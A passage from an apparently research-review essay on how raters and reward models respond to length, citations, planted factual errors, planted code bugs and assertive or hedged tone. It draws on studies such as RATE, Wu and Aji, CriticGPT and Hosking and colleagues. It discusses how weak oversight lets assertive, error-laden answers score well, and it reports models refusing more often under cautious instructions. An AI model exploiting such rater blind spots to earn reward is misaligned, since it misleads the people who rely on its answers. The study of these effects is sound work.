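When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, naive comparisons gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. One of their published samples, a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, is a reason for some caution. It scored 0.134 originally, 0.174 after lengthening and 0.163 after shortening again, so the double-rewrite estimate is about 0.010, a quarter of the single-rewrite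 estimate of 0.040. But the re-shortened version still explains in its opening that these drives come in smaller sizes than hard drives, and the original's opening doesn't. If the second rewrite doesn't restore the original length, the two rewrites differ in length by less than intended, and the estimated effect is small partly for that reason. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the word counts of both versions.

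### Other ways to deal with imperfect edits

A researcher can also measure the effect of an edit that changes nothing important. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question instead changed the answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first result does not by itself show gender bias. They recommend comparing each target edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text.

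When applied to an earlier study of how patient gender and writing style affect medical models, this method found a significant effect in only 5 of 120 tests. It did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it doesn't make every effect disappear.

This would be easy to copy with human raters, who could see a paraphrase of the base response as well as the perturbed response. But the paraphrase matches the amount of editing, not necessarily the kind. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning adds no new claims, so it can't show how much of an apparent length effect comes from added claims.

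Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, faced the same problem while trying to make reward models less sensitive to properties such as length and confidence. They used rewrites in both directions and included a separate training term for changes that all the rewrites share, to avoid confusing polish with length. Their method probably has the same weakness as RATE, since this term wouldn't capture a change that occurs only when the model lengthens an answer.

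A statistical approach is to accept the off-target changes, measure them and adjust for them. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content and style. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with this in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. An embedding detailed enough to capture all the unwanted differences also captures the target property. If that property is jargon, the adjustment requires two texts that match on everything, including jargon, even though only one of them has jargon, and no such texts exist. A cruder embedding avoids this problem but misses some of the unwanted differences. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the information about the target property from the embedding before adjusting. This reduced the error considerably in simulations where they knew the true effect, but they had not yet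 tried it on human judgments.

### What carries over to human raters

The logic of double rewriting is the same whether people or reward models do the scoring, and Bharadwaj and colleagues have used it with people. Human scoring is much more expensive, though. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues roughly $60, and a reward model can score all of them without the fatigue or inconsistency of human raters.

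Human ratings are much noisier. Suppose the gap between a rater's scores for the two versions varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 points with 80% power then takes (2.8 × 1.5 / 0.2)² = 441 pairs. Separate estimates for answers that originally contained jargon and answers that didn't would take 441 pairs of each. Double rewriting needs no more ratings than single rewriting, because raters still score two texts per pair. Measuring the effect of the polish also requires rating the originals, which increases the number of ratings by 50%.

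The upper limit of a rating scale can also violate the additivity assumption. If polish has already raised an answer's rating to 4.9 out of 5, jargon can add at most 0.1 points. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because a rater can always prefer one excellent answer to another.

Twice-rewritten text is also further from what raters normally see. This probably matters less for language model responses, which are already fairly polished, than it did for Reber and colleagues' film reviews. But two rounds of rewriting may still leave both versions unusually smooth, and collecting more ratings won't show whether raters treat jargon differently in ordinary answers. A small set of pairs in which an editor changes only the technical terms by hand would be a useful check. If raters prefer jargon by about the same amount with both methods, the rewriting is less likely to be responsible for the preference.

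### Properties that exist only in the text

Political scientists worry about the same problem when they test how people respond to campaign ads or speeches. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer use the term "latent treatment" for a property, such as negativity or confidence, that a researcher can change only by changing the text.

Giving people randomly chosen texts doesn't isolate the effect of one property. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of campaign ad. A negative tone lowers turnout from 40% to 35% in one kind and from 50% to 39% in the other, so the average effect is −8 points. Now suppose three quarters of the negative ads are of the first kind, but only a third of the non-negative ads are. Average turnout is 36% among people who saw a negative ad and 46.7% among the rest, a gap of −10.7 points. Randomisation made the two groups of people comparable,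 but the gap still overstates the effect because the negative ads are more often of the kind that has lower turnout whatever its tone.

The simple comparison is right only if the unmeasured features of the texts are unrelated to the property or have no effect on the outcome. Fong and Grimmer call a violation "aliasing", because the effect of one feature can be mistaken for the effect of another. Separately, if the property's effect varies between texts, an experiment with one text per condition may give an answer that is correct for the texts it used but wrong for texts in general. Of the 29 survey experiments that Fong and Grimmer reviewed from two leading political science journals, 66% had a possible aliasing problem and 97% used a single text per condition.

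Their remedy is to write many versions. To test whether hearing about past American commitments made people more willing to support protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 versions of the passage about the commitment and randomly combined them with other arguments, giving 555,660 possible texts. In a sample of about 2,000 people, mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. They noticed that texts with the commitment also contained more dates, which might make people think of an earlier period of American power. Because the dates varied from text to text, they could adjust for them without running a new experiment. The estimate fell only to 4.7. When they repeated the experiment ten months later, the effect was smaller, at 2.7 points before adjustment and 2.5 after.

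Researchers could use several rewriting models and several wordings of the instruction to separate the intended change from accidental ones. If one model tends to add cheerful openings when it adds jargon and another doesn't, researchers can measure the openings and adjust for them. This fails when two features always change together. If every lengthened answer also contains extra claims, more versions won't separate the effect of length from the effect of the claims, and it would be more accurate to call the property "longer, with more claims".

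Researchers can also use software to search for unintended changes, an idea that goes back to *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016). A search through thousands of features will find some that match the ratings by chance, so *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking for features in one part of the data and estimating their effects in the other.

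### What a perfect edit still changes

Even an edit with no off-target changes can affect what a rater believes about the rest of the response. If an editor adds a citation to the exercise answer, after the sentence about 150 minutes of activity, and changes nothing else, a rater might reasonably think that someone who cites a source has probably checked the other claims too.

Survey researchers have studied this carefully. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and say whether they would support attacking it. At random, the text described the country as a democracy or not. The researchers wanted to know the effect of believing that the country was a democracy, with people's other beliefs about it held constant. They call this condition information equivalence. If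 B stands for someone's beliefs about everything else in the scenario, it requires

B when the text says "democracy" = B when the text says "not a democracy"

To test it, Dafoe and colleagues asked about ten things the text didn't mention, such as the country's religion, wealth and oil reserves ten years earlier. In the basic version of the experiment, the answers to all ten questions differed significantly between the two groups. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white, mostly Christian country that was allied with the United States. This is reasonable, because real democracies are more likely to have these traits. Dafoe and colleagues expect people to fill in missing details from what they know about the world, so an experimenter can often predict which beliefs will change.

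Suppose 80% of answers with citations are accurate, compared with 50% of those without, and raters know this from experience but can't check the facts. They would give 4 points to an answer they knew was accurate and 2 to one they knew was inaccurate. They would therefore rate an answer with a citation 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 and one without 3.0. In a perfectly controlled experiment, adding a citation would raise ratings by 0.6, even though these raters care only about accuracy.

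### Which claims survive

The claim that adding a citation raises these raters' scores by 0.6 still holds. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the effect of presenting information from the effect of changing one belief while all others stay the same. The citation experiment measures the first. This is often the effect a developer needs, because a preference label goes into training in the same form whether the rater liked the citation or trusted the answer more because of it.

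The experiment doesn't show that raters were wrong to prefer cited answers, because that depends on cue validity, which is how well a surface property predicts real quality among naturally occurring answers. If cited answers are more accurate, a rater who can't check the facts does well to prefer them, though this doesn't help with the experimenter's pairs, where the citation was added at random. If models cite sources just as often when they are wrong, preferring citations is a bad habit. The experiment also doesn't show that raters like citations for their own sake, or that they care more about appearances than accuracy.

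The same applies to inserted errors. If a rater notices one wrong number and takes off 2 points, part of that penalty may be for the number and part for other mistakes the rater now suspects. The total drop is a sound estimate of how inserting the error affects ratings, but not of how much the rater minds that particular error.

### How to probe what raters infer

The simplest test of whether raters infer other properties from an edit is to have a separate group read one version each and judge something the edit didn't touch, such as whether the sentences without a citation are correct. If their judgments differ between versions that are otherwise identical, the raters must be drawing inferences from the edit. If the answers had been rewritten instead, the same result would be ambiguous, because the rewriting might also have changed those sentences.

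Telling people not to make inferences doesn't seem to work. Dafoe and colleagues told some participants to treat the scenario as general and not think of a specific country, but their beliefs about the unmentioned details differed just as much.

Stating the missing details works better, but only for those details and closely related ones. When the text specified the country's alliances and trade, the two groups' beliefs about these differed less, but their beliefs about religion, race and oil still differed a lot. For answers by language models, an experimenter could tell raters that an expert had checked every claim. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving this kind of information to some participants and withholding it from others. If the 0.6-point advantage of citations disappears once raters know that both answers are accurate,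 they were probably using citations as a sign of accuracy. If 0.4 points remain, most of the effect has another cause, perhaps that a citation lets the reader look up more.

Dafoe and colleagues had the most success with a story in which chance determined whether a country stayed democratic. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy, and the president either died, which led to a military dictatorship, or survived. Because the outcome depended on where the bullet hit, it gave people little information about the country's religion or wealth, and most of the differences in their beliefs shrank a great deal. In every version of the experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy, so the unwanted inferences had not created the main result in this case.

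A rating experiment could use the same idea by telling raters that the website shows or hides an answer's citations at random. A rater who believes this has no reason to think the version with visible citations was written more carefully. But the explanation draws attention to citations, and some raters may not believe it. In another of Dafoe and colleagues' studies, a lottery decided which employees got free childcare, and people still imagined somewhat different employers depending on whether they had won. They may have guessed that a firm where they lost had only a few places.

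## Do raters notice factual errors that have been inserted?

If most raters miss factual errors, a model trained on their labels will learn that false claims are not penalized. Researchers can test whether raters notice errors by planting some. Wu and Aji did this with GPT-4's answers to everyday questions. Medical researchers had already tried it on journals' peer reviewers, and others have since planted bugs in code and mistakes in advice to doctors.

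### Twelve answers to each question

Wu and Aji used a factorial design that combined two answer lengths, about 100 and about 50 words, with six kinds of answer. One kind was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two had no planted factual errors but were in bad English. GPT-4 wrote one as an advanced learner who makes spelling mistakes and the other as an intermediate learner who makes grammatical mistakes.

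The correct answer to a question about how to deal with stress recommends exercise, a healthy diet and enough sleep. The version with minor errors recommends sleeping for 10 hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen. The version with major errors recommends 10 cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", which combines yoga with playing the flute.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowd raters judged the 5,280 comparisons, choosing one answer or calling a tie. GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged them too. Twenty experts judged the smaller sample of 200 comparisons. Each expert had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and attended two tutorials on the criteria, but they weren't chosen for their knowledge of stress or any other subject. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, which left little time to look things up.

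### From wins to ratings

Wu and Aji summarised the results with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. They treated each of the twelve kinds of answer as a player that starts with 1000 points. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as half and a loss as 0. After each comparison, A's rating changes by

32 × (actual score − expected score)

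Two newcomers each have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The order of the games affects the final ratings, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the games in random order. The expected-score curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model but in different units, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

Crowd raters' choices gave the long correct answers an Elo rating of 1091 and the long answers with major errors 1025. With that 66-point gap, the correct answer's expected score against the one with errors is 1/(1 + 10^(−66/400)), or about 59%. Experts' choices gave ratings of 1162 and 892, for an expected score of about 83%, and GPT-4's choices gave 1482 and 861, for about 97%.

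The table shows the formula's results for other pairs. Each figure is the expected score of the first answer named. All the answers have about 100 words except those marked "short", and "bad grammar" means the intermediate learner's answer.

| Pair | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct vs one minor error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Correct vs three minor errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
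| Correct vs three major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Correct vs bad grammar | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct vs correct but short | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Three major errors vs correct but short | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |
| Three major errors vs bad grammar | 51% | 22% | 63% | 61% |

### Do judges mind a false claim less than a short or clumsy answer?

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that are too short or ungrammatical. The last two rows of the table test this conclusion, and the result differs for each group.

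Crowd raters preferred a long answer with three major factual errors to a short correct one 58% of the time. When they chose between an answer with major factual errors and one with bad grammar, they picked each about half the time.

The experts' ratings don't fit the claim. Experts would prefer a short correct answer to a long one with major errors 69% of the time, and would prefer an ungrammatical answer to that long one 78% of the time. But they would pick a long answer with just one minor error over the short correct one about 65% of the time, which is understandable when the error is something like an invented meditation teacher.

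GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged grammatical errors harshly, so the claim about grammar fits them. The claim about brevity fits them only when the factual errors were minor. GPT-4 would choose a long answer with three minor factual errors over a short correct one 65% of the time, but one with three major factual errors only 21% of the time.

The comparison also depends on the number of errors. The intermediate learner's answers had to contain at least five major mistakes of grammar and fluency, while the factually wrong ones had about three false claims. The order might have reversed with two grammatical mistakes and six false claims, so finding out which kind of error people mind more in general would require testing several amounts of each.

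### Longer answers

All four groups of judges rated the long version above the short one for every kind of answer. The average gap was 93 points for crowd raters (an expected score of 63% for the longer version), 154 for experts (71%), 316 for GPT-4 (86%) and 259 for Claude-1 (82%).

Wu and Aji also counted how often the longer answer won across all comparisons. It won 57% of the time with crowd raters, 52% with experts, 68% with GPT-4 and 67% with Claude-1. These figures are lower partly because they include pairs of similar length, where the "longer" answer may have only a few extra words. But this doesn't explain why experts favored longer answers more than the crowd did on one measure and less on the other. With so few expert comparisons, neither expert figure is very reliable.

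Preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake. The model judges were told to consider the level of detail, and 100 correct words usually contain more advice than 50.

### How much the ratings can support

Because GPT-4 wrote each flawed answer from scratch, the flawed answers differ from the correct ones in more than their errors. In the stress example, the version with minor errors also recommends tennis, yoga and running a marathon, none of which appear in the correct version. Made-up names may also make an answer sound more specific, and if raters like specific advice, this could hide how much they penalize the errors. Changing only "10 hours" back to "8 hours" by hand would have isolated the effect of that error.

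The expert results also rest on very few comparisons. The twelve versions make 66 possible pairs, with about three comparisons each, so the 83% comes mostly from how the two versions did in comparisons with the others. Each version took part in about 33 comparisons, which gives its rating a standard error of very roughly 60 points and the gap between two ratings a standard error of about 85. The experts' 270-point gap between correct answers and those with major errors is well beyond what chance would produce, and so is the 216-point advantage of bad grammar over major errors. The 137-point advantage of the short correct answer could be due to chance. The expert results therefore contradict the claim about grammar fairly clearly, but the claim about brevity only tentatively.

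The judges also disagreed with each other a great deal. Wu and Aji measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.08 between crowd raters and experts. Given how often each group chose the first answer, the second answer or a tie, they would agree by chance on about 38% of comparisons, so a kappa of 0.08 means they agreed on roughly 43%. GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a kappa of 0.51 and agreed on about 74%.

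The experts agreed about as little with GPT-4 (0.09) as with the crowd, even though the experts and GPT-4 both penalised major errors heavily. The crowd's disagreement with the experts therefore does not by itself show that the crowd rated badly. Many of the pairs were close, such as one minor error against none, and experts called a tie in 20% of comparisons while GPT-4 did so in 5%.

### Asking about accuracy alone

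Crowd raters may have seen the errors but cared more about other things. Wu and Aji's results can test this, because they asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately and computed a rating for each.

Asking crowd raters about accuracy separately didn't help them notice errors. When they rated accuracy alone, the long correct answer had an expected score of 54% against the long one with major errors, lower than the 59% from the overall question. Between the short versions, it was 51%. Length affected their accuracy ratings more. The long correct answer had an expected score of 63% against the short correct one, so crowd raters seem to have treated longer answers as more accurate.

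Experts did much better, choosing the long correct answer over the one with major errors 78% of the time. GPT-4 also improved: on the overall question it had rated a long answer with one minor error far above a short correct answer, but on accuracy it rated the short correct answer slightly higher.

Experts marked down the language of answers with major factual errors nearly as much as the language of ungrammatical answers. This looks like the halo effect again, but there were too few comparisons to be sure.

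### Three reasons for a flat rating

If inserting an error barely changes an answer's rating, raters may have missed the error, noticed it but given it little weight, or had no way to check the claim. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the rating alone can't show which one is right.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, helps to separate them. Imagine that reading an answer leaves a rater with some amount of suspicion. Flawed answers arouse more suspicion on average, but correct ones arouse some too. The rater reports an error when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. The hit rate H is the share of flawed answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct answers that the rater flags. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of answer, the rater's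 ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1.

Suppose Ana flags 60% of flawed answers and 50% of correct ones. Her d′ is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25, barely better than guessing. Ben flags only 30% of flawed answers but just 1% of correct ones, so his d′ is −0.52 + 2.33 ≈ 1.8. Ben misses more errors than Ana because he flags an answer only when he is quite sure, but he is much better at telling flawed answers from correct ones. An experiment that counted only the errors found would wrongly rank Ana higher.

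The same quantities explain a flat rating. If a rater takes off w points whenever they flag an answer, the average drop from inserting an error is

w × (H − F)

A drop of 0.2 points could come from raters who flag flawed answers only 10 percentage points more often than correct ones but take off 2 points when they flag one. It could also come from raters who notice nearly every error (a gap of 80 percentage points) but take off only 0.25 points.

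Raters show a different pattern on claims they can't check. Suppose an answer says that a treatment cuts the risk of a heart attack by 34%, and the experimenter changes this to 43%. A cautious rater might doubt both figures, so that H and F are both 40% and the drop is zero, even if the rater reads carefully and cares a lot about accuracy. This rater would need a source, rather than more effort, to notice the error.

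The most likely explanation for the results from Wu and Aji's crowd raters is that many didn't read closely, despite the 20-second wait. They barely reacted even to bad English, which is visible on the page. When they were asked only about language, the correct answer's expected score against the intermediate learner's was just 56%. Giving accuracy little weight can't be the whole explanation, because that should have mattered much less when they were asked only about accuracy. Difficulty checking claims can't explain much of the result for major errors either, since raters could doubt that 10 cups of coffee a day cures stress without looking it up.

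As a judge, GPT-4 identified an error but gave it little weight. One answer about workplace conflict recommended the "Ollivander Method", which GPT-4 recognized as coming from *Harry Potter*, not conflict resolution. It still chose that answer over a short, correct one with language mistakes because the flawed answer had more detail.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Peer reviewers provide a more direct test of noticing, because they have to write down what is wrong. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number. A group that didn't know it was taking part in a study did no differently from the rest.

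In a larger trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three papers to each of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about a third at best.

These experiments have a cleaner manipulation than Wu and Aji's, because the researchers inserted errors into an existing paper and left the rest of it alone. But they counted only hits, meaning inserted errors that reviewers reported. Without a count of objections to sound parts of the paper, nobody can calculate d′. Some reviewers may also have noticed errors they didn't mention. No group reviewed the paper without the errors, so the results don't show how much the errors lowered reviewers' opinion of it.

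There is some evidence that noticing an error affects a reviewer's recommendation. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper had spotted it, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. Finding the flaw may have led reviewers to recommend rejection, but careful reviewers may also both find more flaws and reject more papers, and reviewers who have already decided to reject a paper have a reason to list everything wrong with it.

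Schroter and colleagues compared face-to-face training and a self-taught package with no training, and found that training had only small effects. According to a summary by ASAPbio, both trained groups at first found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

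### When raters mark errors that aren't there

False alarms are common when crowd workers have to mark errors directly. In *LLMs as Span Annotators (2025)*, researchers checked 108 of the errors that crowd workers had marked in short texts generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test. If a study counts such marks as errors found without checking them, a careless rater who marks half the text will seem good at finding errors.

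Two people can also find quite different errors in the same text. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two human annotators who marked 176 and 154 errors in one set of texts. Their marks had an overlap score of 0.20 on a strict measure and 0.34 on a looser one, where 1 would mean identical marks. The annotators could label a claim "non-checkable" if nobody could verify it with the material at hand, which kept it separate from claims that looked wrong.

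### Bugs planted in code

Software should be easier to check, because a reviewer can run it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at OpenAI in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT. They explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review, which gave the researchers a record of exactly what was wrong. The researchers also asked them to confirm that a critic, a language model that points out problems in code, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

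Other contractors then reviewed the code. They came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, reported a median of five years of Python experience, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. Even so, ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained to critique code, caught many more of the planted bugs.

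After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three explanations for the bugs that went unreported. The most important was that people made fewer comments overall. The next was that some contractors lacked knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library, and the last was that some bugs were very hard to find. The low number of comments probably reflects both bugs that people missed and doubts that they didn't think worth writing down. The contractors' lack of knowledge is similar to the problem of a claim that the rater can't check.

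The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human reviewers because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. People made far fewer petty or imaginary complaints than either critic. In signal detection terms, they had a low hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, so they may have caught fewer bugs partly because they had a high threshold for reporting them, as with Ben.

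The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT raised, which has much the same effect as moving the threshold. When it raised more, it caught more bugs but also made more false claims. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews did better than that trade-off allowed, because their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but had fewer false claims. This looks like a real improvement in telling good code from bad.

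Contractors preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. ChatGPT's own bugs were generally easier for people to spot, partly because they came from code where an earlier rater had already caught a problem.

### Wrong advice to doctors

Clinicians are a useful comparison because they have expert knowledge and a strong reason to use it. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unchanged, and for each error, 13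 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to fix it properly. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one erroneous reply, although 75% of the group found the drafts safe.

The physicians didn't have to say what they had noticed, so an unedited draft is consistent with all three explanations. Their edits to the 14 sound drafts would help show whether they were responding to errors, because a physician who also rewrites half of those is mostly editing regardless of errors.

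In another trial, which NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. They were randomly assigned either error-free suggestions or ones with serious planted errors. Those given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though everyone had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The comparison is well controlled, but it measures how the doctors reasoned rather than how they rated the advice, and a doctor might act on advice they would have rated poorly.

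An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues makes it easier to rule out claims that can't be checked, because the evidence was in front of the readers. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes how 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested category from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers categorised 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers went from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but the experts still followed bad advice often. (The 82.3% may overstate how well they would do alone, since a correct suggestion helps too.)

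The suggestions in that experiment were labels attached to images, so the result may not transfer to someone reading a paragraph about stress. It does suggest that a wrong claim can change what experts believe about evidence they are able to judge themselves. Confident wording might make this effect stronger.

### Questions and conditions that tell the causes apart

The easiest addition is to ask raters, after they give their overall rating, to mark anything they believe is false. They have to do this for the correct versions too, because the false-alarm rate can't be measured otherwise. A "can't tell" option lets them mark claims they doubt but can't verify.

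Raters may not remember or admit what they noticed, so it also helps to test separate groups under different conditions. One group might get a warning that some answers contain errors, another a reliable source on the topic, and a third an explanation of the planted error. The results should differ depending on which of the three causes is responsible.

| Why the rating was flat | Raters mark the error when asked? | After a warning | With a reliable source | With the error explained |
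|---|---|---|---|---|
| They didn't see it | Rarely | The gap between versions grows | The gap grows if they use the source | The gap grows |
| They saw it but gave it little weight | Often | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| They couldn't check it | They choose "can't tell", for both versions | Both versions may lose points, so the gap stays small | The gap grows | The gap grows |

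Suppose an inserted error lowers ratings by 0.2 points normally, by 0.3 when raters are warned, and by 1.8 when they are given a source. Then most raters cared about the error and read carefully enough, but couldn't verify the claim. If ratings still dropped by only 0.2 even after the error was explained to raters, telling them to read more carefully wouldn't help. The developer would have to decide whether raters are right to give the error so little weight.

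McAleese and colleagues tried something close to the last condition. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code, and had CriticGPT look for problems. Where it raised one, people reviewed the answer again with the criticism, and in 24% of cases they said the criticism had identified a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without any criticism, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

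So many of those raters would have cared about the errors if they had known about them. But the two percentages come from different sets of answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were probably worse to begin with. Some of its objections may also have been wrong but persuasive. Any condition that explains an error could mislead raters in the same way, so some raters should see an equally confident explanation of a nonexistent error in a correct answer. If their ratings fall by nearly as much, raters are responding to the claim that there is an error rather than to the error itself.

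## Do confident or hedged wordings change how raters judge the same content?

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by how sure it sounds. "Thimphu is the capital of Bhutan" and "I'm not sure, but I think Thimphu is the capital of Bhutan" give the same answer, but someone who knows little about Bhutan could easily trust the confident version more.

Wording could affect how highly people rate an answer (preference), how likely they think it is to be correct (belief), and whether they act on it (reliance). One can change without the others. For example, someone might like a cautious answer for its honesty and still look the fact up elsewhere.

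### Whole answers in a different tone

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to request a cautious or assertive tone, or simple or complex words, and gave no such instruction for some answers. They collected 7,200 annotations, including quality checks, on the resulting 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowd raters scored overall quality, marked seven kinds of error and rated the tone.

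The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that the crowd and the researchers each marked as having an error. An answer is inconsistent if it misrepresents something in the user's request, such as the article it was meant to summarise.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers |
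|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Even with no instruction about tone, the crowd marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did, although the task told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. (The pay rates suggest that they spent under three minutes on each pair of answers, so they probably didn't look up much.)

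Assertive wording widened the gap between the error rates found by the researchers and by the crowd. The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowd found them less than a third as often. The crowd caught at most 9% (2.2/24.6) of the factually wrong answers in the assertive set, compared with 21% with no instruction and 57% with the cautious instruction. These upper limits assume that every mark the crowd made was right, and some were probably false alarms. We can't tell from these rates whether a cautious tone makes raters better at spotting errors or just suspicious of everything.

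Complexity didn't have the same effect on perceived factual errors. The crowd marked factual errors about as often in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers marked them somewhat less often in complex ones. But both assertive and complex wording seemed to hide repetition. The researchers marked 10.5% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the crowd marked only 1.2%. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, so the crowd wasn't only missing errors that were hard to check.

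Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, and assertive and complex answers scored slightly higher than those written with no instruction about style. Quality correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53). The 0.68 may exaggerate the role of tone, though, because the question about tone was how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and good reasons make an answer more persuasive however it's worded.

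### When one bad impression spreads

Tone might affect perceived errors through raters' overall impression of the answer, as in the halo effect. Support for this idea comes from mismatched responses, which answered a different question from the one asked. Hosking and colleagues used them in their first experiment, which had no instructions about tone.

Raters nearly always noticed when a response didn't match the prompt. They also marked these responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response less true. They didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decide whether a response is good or bad, and that this affects their judgment of specific errors.

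The factual marks have another possible explanation, though I think an overall impression is the better one. In two of the three tasks, the prompt supplies the facts. If a product description gives a kettle's capacity, a rater will probably check it against the specification in the prompt, which is the wrong specification for a mismatched response. This doesn't explain the marks for self-contradiction, because a rater can judge that from the response alone.

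### What else the instructions changed

The instruction to be cautious changed the content of answers as well as their tone. For example, when told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B described how to make regular gin instead.

Refusals rose from 3.5% with no instruction to 24% with the cautious instruction. The researchers left refusals out of the main results and reported that including them didn't significantly change the conclusions. But if the models refused the hardest requests, the remaining cautious answers cover easier ones, which could partly explain why they contained fewer errors.

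The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which should have led the crowd to mark fewer errors in them. The crowd marked more, so length is unlikely to explain its behaviour.

A more serious rival explanation is that the cautious answers were lower in quality. The researchers found relevance errors in 14.6% of the cautious answers and 5.3% of the assertive ones. If a bad impression makes raters doubt the facts, they may have doubted the cautious answers because those answers were less useful, regardless of their tone.

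The estimates of the true error rates also depend on the judgement of three researchers who had a hypothesis and could recognise an assertive answer on sight. The samples are small, with about 14 factually wrong answers out of 57 in the assertive set and 6 out of 48 in the cautious set. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in nine, so the assertive answers may not have contained more errors. But for the crowd to be right, the assertive answers would have to contain less than a third as many errors as the cautious ones, which is very hard to reconcile with these counts.

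### Changing only the opening words

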